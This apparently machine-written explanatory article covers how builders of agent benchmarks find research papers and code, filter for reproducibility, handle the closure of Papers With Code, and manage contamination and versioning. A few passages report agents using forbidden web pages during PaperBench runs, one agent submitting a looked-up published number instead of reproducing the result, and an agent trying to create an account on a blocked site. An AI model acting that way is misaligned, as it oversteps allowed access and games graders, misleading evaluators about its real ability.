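# Building agent benchmarks from real research repositories: finding papers, filtering for reproducibility and covering different fields

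## What these benchmarks measure and why reproducible papers are hard to find

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, with a fixed scoring method, that researchers use to compare AI systems. An agent benchmark tests agents, which are language models that work in a loop with tools such as a shell and a file editor until they submit a result. Some agent benchmarks take their tasks from published science. The builder picks a paper and gives the agent its text, its code or both. The builder then usually compares the agent's submission with a reference result, a number fixed before any agent ran.

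The code is normally in a research repository, the collection of files that authors release with a paper, most often on the hosting site GitHub. A well-organized repository contains the source code, a README file that explains how to run it, a list of the required software libraries with their version numbers, the data or a link to it, and sometimes the weights, which are the learned parameters of a trained model. Code, data and weights are all artifacts, meaning anything released with a paper that a reader needs to obtain its results.

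Many repositories are incomplete. *Code Sharing In Prediction Model Research* (2026) describes 380 of them. About 80% had a README, but only 52% had one that explained the code's purpose and expected outputs. About 38% listed their dependencies, 22% gave version numbers and 37% included any data. Without version numbers, code that worked when it was uploaded can break when one of its libraries changes.

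The literature uses overlapping names for two activities. Reproduction means obtaining a paper's result again with the original code and data. Reimplementation, which many researchers call replication, means obtaining the result with new code written from the paper's description.

Four benchmarks illustrate most of the choices a builder faces. In *SUPER* (2024), agents set up and run experiments from little-known repositories in machine learning and natural language processing. *CORE-Bench* (Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) has 270 tasks based on 90 papers in computer science, social science and medicine, and the agent answers questions about the output of each paper's code. *DeltaML-Bench* (Moukpe, Aryal and Kenney, 2026) has 48 tasks in which the agent must beat the score a paper reports, found using Papers With Code, a database that links papers to their code. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe,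 Ding and colleagues, 2026) uses 100 papers from the 2025 NeurIPS conference and gives the agent whatever the authors released, which for some papers included no code.

### One task from start to finish

The opening example in *SUPER* gives a fair picture of the work. The agent is given a repository and told to train a model with a new optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the weights during training) and report how well the model does on a custom dataset. It installs the libraries, downloads the dataset and edits the repository's loading code to accept it. When the agent launches the training script, it hits a conflict because the code needs particular library versions that the authors never listed. The agent sorts out the versions and launches the script again. When training ends, it reads the metric from the output and submits it in the required format.

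Each task also specifies a few settings, such as loading only the first ten examples or making a single pass over the data. These keep the run short and ensure that agents that do the task correctly get the same number. The hired experts who first solved the tasks had to report every choice the instructions left open, even which character separates two fields, and the builders then added those choices to the instructions.

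Little of this work is intellectually deep, but people still find it hard. In a 2023 study by Storks and colleagues, cited in *SUPER*, both novices and experienced researchers named setting up the code base as the most difficult part of reproducing an experiment. The obstacles can be very specific. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes a CORE-Bench task in which the training code crashed because the path to the working folder was longer than the 108 bytes that one kind of Unix connection allows. Nothing in the paper or its README would have helped, but several agents traced the crash to its cause and got past it by setting the number of data-loading processes to zero.

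### How much the agent starts with

Tasks differ most in how much of this work the agent must do itself, and each kind of task requires different things from a paper.

CORE-Bench covers the easier end with three levels that use the same papers and questions. At the Easy level, the agent receives the complete output of a successful run and only has to find the answer in it, such as a model's test accuracy after the tenth round of training. At the Medium level, it receives a Dockerfile and instructions for running it. The Dockerfile is used to build a container, an isolated software environment with everything the code needs. At the Hard level, the agent receives the code, the data and a README, and must install the libraries, work out the right command, run it and find the answer.

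A paper can be used at the Easy level if someone has run its code successfully and the output has labels that questions can refer to. The Medium level also requires a container that still builds and a simple command that starts the experiment. For the Hard level, the code must also run on a machine other than the one it was packaged on, with libraries that are still available, and give nearly the same numbers each time. All 90 papers had to meet the Hard level's conditions because each paper is used at all three levels.

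The levels once separated agents well. In 2024, the best agent scored 60% at the Easy level and 21% at the Hard level. By June 2026, Nadgir and colleagues had corrected the Hard tasks, and the top agent solved all 39 in the new version. The Hard level is now saturated, meaning the best agents score so high that accuracy no longer separates them.

In *From Reproduction to Replication*, Kim, Wilf and colleagues (2025) built AutoExperiment, a benchmark for tasks that fall between running existing code and writing it from scratch. They took the working repositories of four papers, picked out 85 functions that contain the core logic of the experiments, and deleted the bodies of one to five functions at a time. The agent gets the paper without its numerical results, the command that runs the experiment, and a working software environment. It must write the missing functions, run the experiment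 and report results within 5% of the original code's.

The design produces many tasks from only four papers. Deleting one function at a time gives 85 tasks, deleting two from the same paper gives 977, and deleting five gives 275,990, of which Kim and colleagues ran at most 100. The tasks also get much harder as more functions are deleted. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed 36.5% of tasks with one function missing and 9.6% with two. The selection criteria suggest why there are so few papers. The code must reproduce the paper's results, and the text must be complete enough for someone to write the code from it. To meet the second condition, Kim and colleagues chose papers that had already been replicated in the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, an event in which independent researchers test published papers. They then kept only those with well-maintained repositories and a clear match between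 passages of text and pieces of code.

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) gives the agent one of 20 papers from the 2024 ICML conference and requires it to write its own repository, including a single script that runs all the experiments. The agent may not use the authors' code. Starace and colleagues found that 10 of 646 runs used forbidden web pages, and they set those runs' scores to zero. Grading uses 8,316 pass-or-fail requirements, which they wrote with one author of each paper.

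A task like this does not need released code, but it depends on the paper's text. Starace and colleagues looked for papers with a substantial experiment that fits on one machine, needs no closed model such as GPT-4 and no new data from human participants, and is described in enough detail to rebuild. They still did not trust the text alone, so they asked for author help with 42 papers, received it for 20, and attached a sheet of the authors' clarifications to each paper.

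Older evidence supports this caution. In *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*, Raff (2019) tried to implement 255 papers without looking at the authors' code and succeeded with 162 (63.5%). Success was associated with authors answering e-mail, fully specified settings and, most strongly, readability. Whether the authors had released code made no significant difference. The readability result is partly circular, though, because Raff measured readability by how many times a paper had to be reread before it could be implemented, and papers that are harder to implement tend to need more rereading.

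PaperBench and CORE-Bench are close to opposites for someone choosing papers. A paper with working code but an unclear method section suits CORE-Bench, while a clearly written paper with no code could go into PaperBench. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) groups the two together as benchmarks that cover a paper end to end, because it sorts reproduction benchmarks by the size of the job.

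In DeltaML-Bench, the agent gets a paper, its repository, the dataset and the published baseline, which is the score reported in the paper, and must beat that score rather than just reproduce it. One task uses NeuralWalker, a system for predicting properties of molecules. The paper reports a mean error of 0.065 on a standard dataset, and the agent has to get below that. A suitable paper needs a clearly defined metric, accessible data, code that trains on the available hardware, and a baseline that its own code can reach. If the released code does worse than the paper reports, the agent starts at a disadvantage unrelated to its skill. If the code does better, the agent can succeed by running it unchanged.

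Most benchmark builders choose one kind of task and then look for papers that fit it. Salunkhe and colleagues instead chose the task for each paper based on what its release included. Papers with code, data and weights form the Run tier. If the weights are missing, the agent must train the model first (Retrain), and if there is no code, it must implement the method from the text (Reimplement). The best agent in each tier reproduced 41% of the Run papers, 27% of the Retrain papers and 15% of the Reimplement papers, so even with complete releases, the best agent failed on most papers.

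### How often reproduction fails

Benchmark builders filter out papers that can't be reproduced because such papers make scores misleading. Suppose a benchmark used 100 randomly chosen machine-learning papers, all with code and data, and nobody could reproduce 36 of them. A perfect agent would score 64, and a reader of the leaderboard could not tell it from a mediocre agent tested on reproducible papers.

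Siegel and colleagues used only papers whose code they could run themselves, reasoning that the benchmark measures whether an agent can rerun code, not whether the paper is right. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) criticises the resulting selection bias and describes an alternative, REPRO-BENCH, in which the agent rates how far a social-science paper's findings reproduce on a scale from 1 to 4. This makes weakly reproducible papers useful, but someone still has to establish the correct rating for every paper before an agent's answers can be graded.

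The figure of 36 in the example comes from a survey that Siegel and colleagues compiled of earlier attempts to reproduce published work. These are some of its rows:

| Field | Studies checked | Failed | Share failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geosciences | 41 | 39 | 95% |
| Several fields (2022) | 2,000 | 1,480 | 74% |
| Economics (2018) | 203 | 128 | 63% |
| Computer systems | 601 | 311 | 52% |
| Finance | 1,008 | 484 | 48% |
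| Machine learning (2022 challenge) | 28 | 10 | 36% |
| Political science | 71 | 21 | 30% |
| Medicine | 17 | 3 | 18% |

This table should not be used to rank fields, because "failed" does not mean the same thing in every row. The computer-systems study counted only whether the code would execute. Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* that its authors never checked the results, so the true failure rate there can only be higher. The full survey also includes Raff's 255 papers and lists 82 failures, but Raff reports 93. Raff's study does not belong in a survey of papers that failed despite available code and data, because Raff deliberately avoided the authors' code.

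The machine-learning row is the most relevant to these benchmarks. It covers 28 papers from the 2022 round of the reproducibility challenge that came with both code and data. Participants fully reproduced 18 of them. For six, they could not fully reproduce the results even after talking to the authors.

Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues (2024) reported more encouraging results in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*. They chose 30 highly cited AI papers, dropped eight that needed unobtainable data or hardware, and spent up to 40 hours on each of the rest. They at least partly reproduced 86% of the papers with both code and data, compared with 33% of those with data only. Poorly documented data predicted failure, but messy or poorly documented code did not. This suggests that benchmark builders should worry more about whether a paper clearly specifies its dataset than about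 whether its code is tidy.

However, that 86% is only six papers out of seven, and "in part" can mean very little. Gundersen and colleagues recorded a partial success for one paper with code after completing one experiment out of ten. A benchmark builder needs one particular number to come out right, and a partial success may not include it.

The same seven papers also underlie a much larger claim. Coakley and colleagues used language models to check 56,800 conference papers for signs of open practice, and found that the share with both open code and open data rose from 11% in 2014 to 64% in 2024. Another 27% of the 2024 papers had open data without code. They multiplied the first share by 0.86 and the second by 0.33, then added the results to estimate that about 64% of the 2024 papers are reproducible. The trend in sharing rests on a great deal of data, but Coakley and colleagues stress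 that they estimated the reproducibility rate without running anything.

In *The State of Open Science in Software Engineering Research*, Muttakin, Mondal and Roy (2026) report spending about 650 person-hours trying to run research artifacts. They started with all 1,372 research papers from 2015 to 2024 at ICSE, a leading software-engineering conference. Of these, 1,085 linked to artifacts, 941 of the links still worked, and 796 led to something executable. They tried to run a sample of 100 from those 796. Forty ran in full, only 13 of them without modification, and 14 of the 40 reproduced the original results.

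Builders call the share of papers that survive a stage of selection its yield. Some 58% of papers had anything to run, and 14% of those ran in full and matched, for a combined yield of roughly 8%. At that rate, a builder would need more than 1,200 papers to find 100 tasks. Recent machine-learning papers probably do better, since many of the dead links date from 2015 and 2016, but most of the loss came after the code had been obtained.

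Fixing the installation doesn't solve some of these problems. Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026), in *Position*, list several from their own experience in machine learning. Authors sometimes raise their reported score by combining several models, or by averaging predictions over altered copies of each test image, and leave those steps out of the released code. Some report only the best of several training attempts. Others release the weights and the code for using the model but not the code for training it, so outsiders can't check how it was trained.

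*ReproRepo* (2026) collects 7,553 reproducibility problems that users reported on GitHub, covering 1,149 papers selected from a set of 12,686. That 9% is surely a minimum for the share of papers with problems, because nobody reports problems in a repository that nobody tries to use.

Reproducing a single result can take skilled people hours, even when the paper is prominent. Nadgir and colleagues had five evaluators with master's degrees in data science try to reproduce single results from 20 papers, half of them award winners at machine-learning conferences. Working without AI, the evaluators hit the three-hour limit in 5 of 25 attempts.

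The supply of candidates may also have stopped growing. Hicsonmez and colleagues counted how many papers at five leading machine learning and computer vision conferences had public code from 2021 to 2025. After several years of increases, the share with code fell markedly at all five in 2025. At CVPR and ICLR, the decline began in 2023.

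## Where candidate papers and their code come from

A benchmark builder starts with a long list of papers matched to their code. SUPER and DeltaML-Bench both took their lists from Papers With Code, a free website about machine learning that opened in 2018. *Standardization of Post-Publication Code Verification is Possible* (López-Moreno, Kim and Dolores-Cuenca, 2026) describes the site as a community project to which both authors and outsiders could submit results. Meta, which had owned the site since 2019, closed it in July 2025. Builders who want newer papers now have to find them and their code some other way.

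### What Papers With Code recorded

The site linked papers to repositories, to the datasets they used and to tasks such as image classification. It also gathered reported scores into leaderboards, which rank methods on one task and dataset. These records contain most of what a benchmark task needs. For the NeuralWalker task in DeltaML-Bench, for example, the builders needed the code's location, the task and dataset, and the score to beat.

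The records came from several sources, which affects how far a builder can trust them. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) includes the team's own account of its methods. The team found papers by following seven subject categories on the preprint server arXiv and the main machine-learning conferences, and it found code by looking for GitHub repositories that mentioned a paper. It scraped scores from other websites and entered many by hand, and users added a large share according to their own interests. The team said it covered core machine learning well but missed applications in medicine and bioinformatics, which often appear in paywalled journals.

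*Measurement in AI Policy* (2020) summarizes a talk in which Robert Stojnic, one of the site's founders, said the site had more than 120,000 papers, 23,000 papers with code and over 2,500 leaderboards.

Papers With Code let anyone download its records as separate files for papers and their abstracts, links to code, and leaderboards. A benchmark builder could therefore list candidate papers with a short script instead of collecting thousands of PDFs.

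The link file needs careful filtering, though. A copy survives as *links between paper and code* on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Each row pairs one paper with one repository, and three true-or-false fields record whether the repository is official, whether the paper mentions it and whether it mentions the paper. One row pairs a paper about SimulaQron, a simulator for quantum internet software, with an unofficial repository of quantum protocols that the paper doesn't mention. A builder who ignored these fields could give an agent someone else's code and ask it to reproduce the paper's result.

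*SUPER* used little more than the links. It took papers it describes as having the "Text" modality, meaning their datasets consist of text, and repositories from 2021 or later. This gave 5,915 candidates, which it then put through an automated filter.

DeltaML-Bench also depended on the scores. Moukpe and colleagues chose the site because it connected papers, code, datasets and "human-verified metrics". They kept papers published after January 2024 that had public artifacts and a well-defined metric, which left about 380 for human screening.

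A wrong score on the site couldn't affect SUPER's answers, because its builders got every reference result by running an expert's solution. But in DeltaML-Bench, agents have to beat the published score, so an error copied from the site would make a task easier or harder than the builders intended.

### The closure and the surviving copies

According to Codesota's *Papers with Code, retired* (2026), Meta shut the site down without warning. Users began to see error messages on 24 and 25 July 2025, and within days the web address redirected to Hugging Face. Codesota is building a rival site and has an interest in stressing the loss, but the dates fit other evidence. On 28 July, Hugging Face (2025) announced a partial replacement, Trending Papers, which shows papers alongside their code and ranks them by recent GitHub stars. Users give stars to repositories they like or want to follow.

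Much of the data survives in Hugging Face's *paperswithcode Archive*, which contains about 300,000 links between papers and code, 576,000 paper records and 15,000 datasets. Hugging Face dates the files to the end of July. Codesota reports much lower totals for the old site, 79,817 links and 5,628 datasets, so a builder should count the rows in the files rather than quote a published total. Coursera, citing a blog post by Stojnic, gives the license as CC-BY-SA. This license allows reuse if the new work credits the source and carries the same license.

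López-Moreno and colleagues are more pessimistic. They list old benchmark tables and links to independent implementations among what nobody can fully recover. But the surviving link file contains unofficial repositories, including the one for SimulaQron, so the loss looks smaller than they suggest. The more serious problem is that nobody is updating the old records.

As of December 2026, the newest record in the archive is about 16 months old. The archive has no papers that first appeared in 2026, and it can't show whether an older paper's code has since been moved, repaired or deleted. Even RECLAIM's papers come from a conference held more than four months after the copy was made. The archive still suits a benchmark like SUPER, which deliberately uses neglected code with outdated libraries, but it can't supply one that needs papers newer than the models it tests.

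A Hugging Face engineer launched a new site under the old Papers with Code name in May 2026. Niels (2026) reported in *Relaunching PapersWithCode with new features* that the site had about 3,000 evaluation results after its first week. When someone submits a paper, AI software adds its task, repository and scores. The site also accepts papers from outside arXiv, including biology preprints, which could fill one of the old site's gaps.

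So far, the revival of Papers With Code probably helps more with famous papers than with obscure ones. Niels started with the models that Hugging Face's Transformers library supports, and a model usually gets into that library because many people want to use it. López-Moreno and colleagues raise a related concern about Hugging Face's own leaderboards. These require a model to be public on its platform and compatible with its evaluation software, whereas the original Papers With Code accepted results from anywhere.

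### Errors and gaps in the old records

The Papers With Code leaderboards left out many results that belonged on them. In a small test, *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022) picked 20 datasets at random from language and vision research and found 7,595 papers that introduced or cited them. It reviewed 365 of the citing papers and found that 14 had set a new best score. At that rate, the whole group would contain about 291 record-setting papers, but Papers With Code had only 95, or roughly a third.

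That estimate is imprecise because it depends on 14 papers. A standard 95% interval for the share of record-setting papers would put the site's coverage between about 20% and 54%. Even at 54%, a builder who selected papers from the leaderboards would miss almost half of the record-setting papers.

The site's labels for which datasets a paper used also had errors. *ChatPD* (Xu, Ding and Wang, 2025) found that about 83% of them were correct, compared with about 99% for the paper's own system. That system has a language model read the title, the abstract and up to 1,500 tokens (about 1,100 words) from the sections on data and experiments. It cost $6.30 per 10,000 papers, so builders can now recreate this part of the index cheaply.

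Missing labels are harder to notice than wrong ones. *Lessons from Deep Learning applied to Scholarly Information Extraction* (2022) describes a paper that used four datasets (COCO, ImageNet, Kinetics and Cityscapes) but was listed on the site only under COCO. Gaps like this can distort a filter such as SUPER's. The "Text" tag depends on a paper's datasets, so a language paper could drop out of the pool because nobody had entered its dataset.

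*Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023) points out that volunteers had to add datasets to the site by hand, which probably favored well-known ones, and that the site lacked most older datasets. Research is also concentrated on a few datasets. In the 2022 study of benchmark saturation, the top 10% of language datasets and the top 5% of vision datasets each appeared in as many papers as all the others in their field combined. A random sample of papers will therefore keep returning the same datasets unless the builder limits how often each can appear.

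Metric names were also inconsistent. *A critical analysis of metrics used for measuring progress in artificial intelligence* (2020) started with 812 names from the site's data and reduced them by hand to 187 distinct metrics. Many of the original names were synonyms or abbreviations, and some were impossible to identify without opening the paper. More seriously, the 2022 study found that for 87 of 749 metrics, some leaderboards treated a higher score as better and others a lower score.

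In a benchmark like DeltaML-Bench, a mistake about whether a metric should go up or down would reward agents for making a model worse. Suppose a builder wrongly recorded NeuralWalker's error as a score to maximize. An agent that raised the error from 0.065 to 0.078 would have made the model 20% worse, but the change would be scored as a 20% improvement.

Calling Papers With Code's scores "human-verified" also overstates how much people checked them. Timmer, Wan and Hou (2025), in *A Position Paper on the Automatic Generation of Machine Learning Leaderboards*, note that the site put AxCell, a program that extracts results from papers, into production. They also found that only one of the research datasets derived from the site had later been corrected by a human annotator. *LEGOBench* (2024) warns that people could add false results to favor a particular group. It also relies on the site to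 match each score to the right paper, even when the score comes from a comparison in someone else's paper. A later team may have rerun the method with different settings and got a number that isn't in the original paper.

Checking a paper's reported score takes little time compared with running its code. If a person needs three minutes to find the score in the PDF and confirm its dataset, metric and direction, checking all 380 of DeltaML-Bench's candidates would take 19 hours.

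Even accurate leaderboards cover only a small part of each paper's results. *MetaLead* (Timmer, Bölücü and Wan, 2026) records all 3,568 experimental results from 43 papers, an average of 83 per paper. An earlier dataset, which recorded only the best results, had 295 from the same papers. More than half of the 3,568 are results for baselines, and another 840 are for variations on the proposed methods. Many of these could make good reproduction tasks that a builder working only from leaderboards would miss, and some would need much less computing than the headline result.

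### Finding code without an index

The obvious way to find code for new papers is to search their text for links, but the results depend heavily on how thorough the search is. Hicsonmez and colleagues found public code for around 50% of the papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS in 2024, while an earlier study of the same conferences found it for only 20%. They attribute their higher figure to searching the entire paper for web addresses.

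Collecting more links also brings in more wrong or dead ones. A language model used to pick out the links to a paper's code sometimes chose a tool that the authors had only used. More often, the link was right but no longer worked. A benchmark builder therefore has to download each repository and look for training or test code before counting the paper as a candidate.

Some papers don't link to their own code, so a search that starts only from papers will miss some usable code. *Science-Software Linkage* (2021) examined 136 papers whose official repositories cited them, and found that 62 linked back to the repository and 57 (42%) did not. Authors may create a repository after the paper is final, and recent machine-learning papers may link to their code more often than this mixed sample. Papers With Code looked for repositories that mentioned papers, and builders can do the same by searching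 GitHub for a paper's title or arXiv number.

### Other sources and what they favor

Other benchmarks avoid much of this search by starting from an existing collection. ResearchGym uses award-winning papers, and NatureBench uses papers from Nature-family journals. The table compares these collections with those used by the benchmarks introduced earlier.

| Source | Benchmark | What the builder gets | What the source favors |
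|---|---|---|---|
| Papers With Code | SUPER, DeltaML-Bench | Links to code, datasets and scores | Free-to-read machine-learning papers up to July 2025 |
| Code Ocean capsules | CORE-Bench | Code and data packaged with their software | Authors who prepared their code for others |
| One conference, with supplements from OpenReview | RECLAIM | A full list of papers and the files their authors submitted | One field in one year |
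| Reproducibility challenges | AutoExperiment | An outside team's attempt to obtain the results | Experiments that volunteers can afford |
| Award-winning papers | ResearchGym | Work that experts rated highly | Prominent, widely read papers |
| Nature-family journals | NatureBench | Studies from many sciences | Prestigious results |
| Social-science reproduction reports | REPRO-BENCH | A written judgment on each paper | Papers that someone chose to recheck |
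| GitHub issues | ReproRepo | Descriptions of particular failures | Repositories with active users |

Code Ocean saves the benchmark builder the most work. On this platform, authors package their code, data and software environment into a "capsule" that other people can run online. Because the platform isn't limited to machine learning, Siegel and colleagues could include medicine and social science in CORE-Bench. The drawback is that the authors have already solved many of the problems that make ordinary repositories difficult. CORE-Bench's Hard level restores some of that difficulty, but it still uses files that someone once got working.

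RECLAIM draws its papers from a conference, which publishes a full list of accepted papers, so the builder can count how many had no code, no data or no weights. OpenReview, the website that handles the conference's peer review, also hosts files submitted with papers, which can include code that never reached GitHub. RECLAIM's tiers allow for papers with incomplete releases, but a benchmark that needed working code for every paper would have to discard many of them.

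Reproducibility challenges and reproduction reports supply papers that somebody has already tested. The machine-learning reproducibility challenge began at ICLR in 2018 and later continued as a yearly event. López-Moreno and colleagues report that it became an official track at NeurIPS in 2026, which should bring a steady supply of newly tested papers. However, people choose which papers to test and presumably avoid experiments that need more computing power than they have. The supply also shrinks quickly once a benchmark builder adds other conditions. AutoExperiment, for example, has only four papers.

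Badges could serve the same purpose, although none of the benchmarks in the table starts from them. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) awards a "Results Reproduced" badge when independent researchers obtain a paper's results using the authors' artifacts. Since 2025, the journal IEEE Access has offered a "Code Reviewed" badge for code that runs and produces the outputs its authors describe. López-Moreno and colleagues note that ACM-style artifact evaluation usually depends on authors volunteering, so a benchmark built from badges would favor authors who were confident in their code.

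An award or publication in a Nature-family journal is weaker evidence that a paper's code works. Reviewers give awards to research they admire, but few have time to run the experiments. Nature-family journals do help fill the long-standing gap in coverage of medicine and biology. But a benchmark based on either source can't measure how well agents handle the code behind an average paper.

GitHub issues, the public threads where users report problems, are useful for finding known failures. ReproRepo's collection averages between six and seven problems per paper. These problems would suit a benchmark in which agents diagnose or repair faults. They are a poor starting point for a benchmark that needs working code, unless the builder also confirms that somebody fixed them.

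Issues also become outdated when authors change their code. *SciCoQA* (2026), a dataset of mismatches between papers and code, draws on both issues and reproducibility reports. For each mismatch, its builders link to the versions of the paper and code that existed when someone reported it, so that later corrections don't remove the problem. SUPER's builders similarly had their experts record the exact version of each repository and of every library they installed. Any benchmark that uses GitHub needs to record versions, because authors can edit or delete a repository at any time.

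### How popularity affects realism

The choice of source also determines how well known the repositories are. The median repository has 14 GitHub stars in SUPER's expert set and 23 in its larger, automatically generated set. The median for SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark in which agents resolve issues in existing software, is 12,557.

A project with thousands of stars usually has good documentation, active maintainers and many users who have already found the obvious bugs. An agent may also have seen a lot of discussion of it during training. A repository with 14 stars may have had almost no users besides its authors, so the agent is often like a researcher who downloads a little-known paper's code and has nobody to ask. SUPER's 45 expert tasks also come from 45 different repositories, while SWE-bench's 2,300 come from 12, so an agent can't do well on SUPER by knowing a few projects thoroughly.

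The comparison with SWE-bench exaggerates the effect of popularity because SWE-bench consists of general-purpose software rather than research code. ML-Bench is a closer match because it also requires agents to run machine-learning repositories. Its 18 repositories have a median of 9,632 stars, still almost 700 times SUPER's median. Stars are a rough measure because they show how much attention a repository has had, and one that gets little attention can still be tidy.

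Builders looking for papers from 2026 could easily lose this kind of realism by accident, because some sources favor popular work. Trending Papers ranks by recent stars, awards go to papers that people already admire, and issues accumulate in repositories that have users. A full conference list is less affected because it includes papers that got little attention. With any source, builders can record each candidate's star count and deliberately include some repositories with the lowest counts.

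## Choosing recent papers and renewing the set

SUPER, DeltaML-Bench and RECLAIM all exclude papers or repositories from before a certain date. One reason is contamination, the presence of a task's paper, code or answer in a model's training data. A language model can't have memorized a paper that came out after its training cutoff, the date when its training data ends.

Recent code is also easier to run, because the library versions it needs are usually still available. When Siegel and colleagues tested agents on CORE-Bench in 2024, agents at the Hard level often got stuck repeatedly trying to install the same library. Raising the spending limit from $4 to $10 per task increased GPT-4o's score on the training papers from 26% to only 31%.

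Some builders may want that difficulty, since researchers often have to get old software working again. Nadgir and colleagues describe a CORE-Bench task on drug-sensitivity data in which version conflicts blocked a package the code needed. One agent wrote a small substitute containing only what was needed to load the data, fixed code that no longer worked in newer versions of R, and ran the full analysis. A benchmark of papers from the past few months would rarely test this skill.

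### How the limits differ

SUPER has the loosest date limit of the three, accepting repositories from 2021 onward. This gives agents plenty of aging software to repair but does little to prevent contamination. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives a cutoff of August 2023 for Claude Opus 3, which was already in use when SUPER appeared in 2024.

DeltaML-Bench requires papers published after January 2024, and RECLAIM takes all its papers from NeurIPS 2025. In *What Papers Don't Tell You*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) extended ReproduceBench, a benchmark in which agents write a paper's code and try to match the official version's performance. They used 191 papers for training, 30 for validation and, for testing, 40 that they describe as recent.

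Recent test papers have another advantage in that study, because the agent learns common practices from groups of papers with similar code. An older test paper's group could include later projects that copied its code, while few projects have had time to copy a new paper's code.

Builders also have to decide which date to use for each paper. Authors often post papers on arXiv months before the conference, and every paper in RECLAIM has an arXiv version. The safest date is therefore the day the paper or its code first became public.

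### How a fixed limit expires

A fixed date limit protects a benchmark only until models with later training cutoffs appear. DeltaML-Bench's candidates span at most 18 months, from February 2024 to July 2025, when Papers With Code closed. The table compares these dates with the training cutoffs of several models, starting with the two that Moukpe and colleagues tested.

| Model | Training cutoff | Months of the 18 before the cutoff |
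|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 30 September 2024 | 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | March 2025 | 14 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | July 2025 | 18 |
| Claude Fable 5 | January 2026 | 18 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 30 April 2026 | 18 |

The GPT-5 cutoff date is second-hand, from Koog's *GPT5*, a documentation page for a software library. The other dates come from the models' developers. Anthropic gave the date for Claude Sonnet 4 when it released the model, and its list of cutoffs includes Claude Haiku 4.5. The last two dates are from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

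By the time Moukpe and colleagues ran their first agent, the limit therefore no longer ensured that every task was newer than the models' training data. If the 48 tasks were spread evenly over the 18 months, about 27 would be newer than GPT-5's training data and about 11 newer than Claude Sonnet 4's. None would be newer than the training data of the other three models.

RECLAIM's protection also didn't last long. NeurIPS 2025 took place in December 2025, and the training data for Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, runs to January 2026. Anthropic appears to give a June 2026 cutoff for the newer Claude Fable 5.2. NeurIPS usually takes submissions in May, so some papers at the 2026 conference may also have been online before that cutoff.

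A builder can record when each paper became public instead of relying on one date for the whole benchmark. They can then report two scores for every model, one for papers from before its training cutoff and one for papers from after it. The drawback is that the second group shrinks as newer models have later cutoffs, and a score based on 11 tasks is very imprecise.

A model whose training cutoff is later than a paper's publication may not have seen the paper, let alone memorized a little-known repository. If the cutoff is earlier, the agent may still find the paper's results, because many agents can search the web. Nadgir and colleagues gave their agents full web access, and in one run the links to the input data were broken. Instead of repairing the links, the agent looked up the paper's published results online and submitted a number from the wrong experiment. Siegel and colleagues saw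 an agent try to create an account on Code Ocean, the site that hosted the original code, and later blocked the site in their test software.

### What a model may have memorized

The effect of contamination depends on whether the model has already seen what the task withholds. Most of these benchmarks give the agent the paper, so having seen it in training adds little. In DeltaML-Bench, later research is probably a bigger problem. An agent trying to beat NeuralWalker's error of 0.065 would benefit more from remembering a newer method that does better on the same dataset than from remembering the NeuralWalker paper. That advantage grows each year as more follow-up work appears.

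Memorization matters most when the builder has withheld the code. A model that had memorized one of AutoExperiment's repositories could fill in the deleted functions from memory. Salunkhe and colleagues consider this risk lower for their Reimplement papers because those papers' authors released no code. That protection could disappear if the authors or anyone else later publishes an implementation.

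Memorizing a paper's results helps an agent most when the grader checks only the final answer, because the agent could then report a model's test accuracy without running anything. AutoExperiment reduces this risk by withholding the papers' numerical results, though a model could still recall them from training. Salunkhe and colleagues instead tell the agent which value to reach and use a separate language model to trace the reported result back to the run that produced it, so a number copied from the paper scores zero.

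Salunkhe and colleagues rely on their computing cluster being unfamiliar to keep models from reusing a memorized software setup. A model may have seen a paper's released code, but the cluster seldom has the same hardware and software as the original authors' machines, so repeating their setup often fails. The agent also has to request its own graphics processors and decide how long to keep them. This argument is convincing for installation commands and file paths, but weaker for details such as a learning rate or a data-processing step, which work equally well on any machine.

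The evidence that memorization raises scores comes mainly from ordinary software. Moukpe and colleagues cite a 2025 study of SWE-bench by Prathifkumar and colleagues, who argue that performance on such benchmarks may come partly from memory rather than general reasoning. This may apply less to research code, which is usually far less popular than SWE-bench's repositories and so less likely to be memorized.

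CORE-Bench offers some indirect evidence that memory isn't the main factor. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% at the Hard level with one scaffold (the program that gives a model its tools and instructions) and 78% with another. The model had the same training data both times, so memorized answers probably don't explain the extra 36 points, though they could still account for some of the original 42%.

### Keeping a task the same after release

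Benchmark builders can record a repository's version, as SUPER's builders did, by noting its commit, the identifier that the version-control system Git gives to each saved state of the code. They should also keep a copy, because the identifier can't retrieve the code if the authors delete the repository.

The builder's list of package versions should include the packages that the main libraries depend on, because a change in any of them can alter the code's output. To answer one CORE-Bench question, an agent had to report a value from a curve that measures a classifier's accuracy. The original runs used Python 3.6. Nadgir and colleagues found that the answer changed under Python 3.12 with newer libraries, so an agent could run the code correctly and still fail the task.

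Even a complete list of package versions is useful only while package servers still offer them. A container image is safer because it stores the installed files. A Dockerfile contains only the instructions for building an image, and following them usually means downloading the packages again. An image can still fail on a machine with a different graphics processor or driver, so the benchmark builder should record the hardware and driver too.

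Benchmark builders also need to keep copies of the datasets. DeltaML-Bench puts each repository and dataset in the task's container before the agent starts, so they don't have to be downloaded during the test. This takes more storage, and some dataset licenses don't allow the builder to share copies.

CORE-Bench shows how live downloads make results harder to repeat. One task required a dataset from a web address that had stopped working by December 2025, about 15 months after the benchmark's release. Agents tested after the address stopped working could not solve the task, so their highest possible score on the 45-task benchmark was 2.2 percentage points lower than that of agents tested earlier. Nadgir and colleagues found four unsolvable tasks in all, because data or software was unavailable or the results varied between runs. Even a perfect agent could therefore expect to score only about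 91%.

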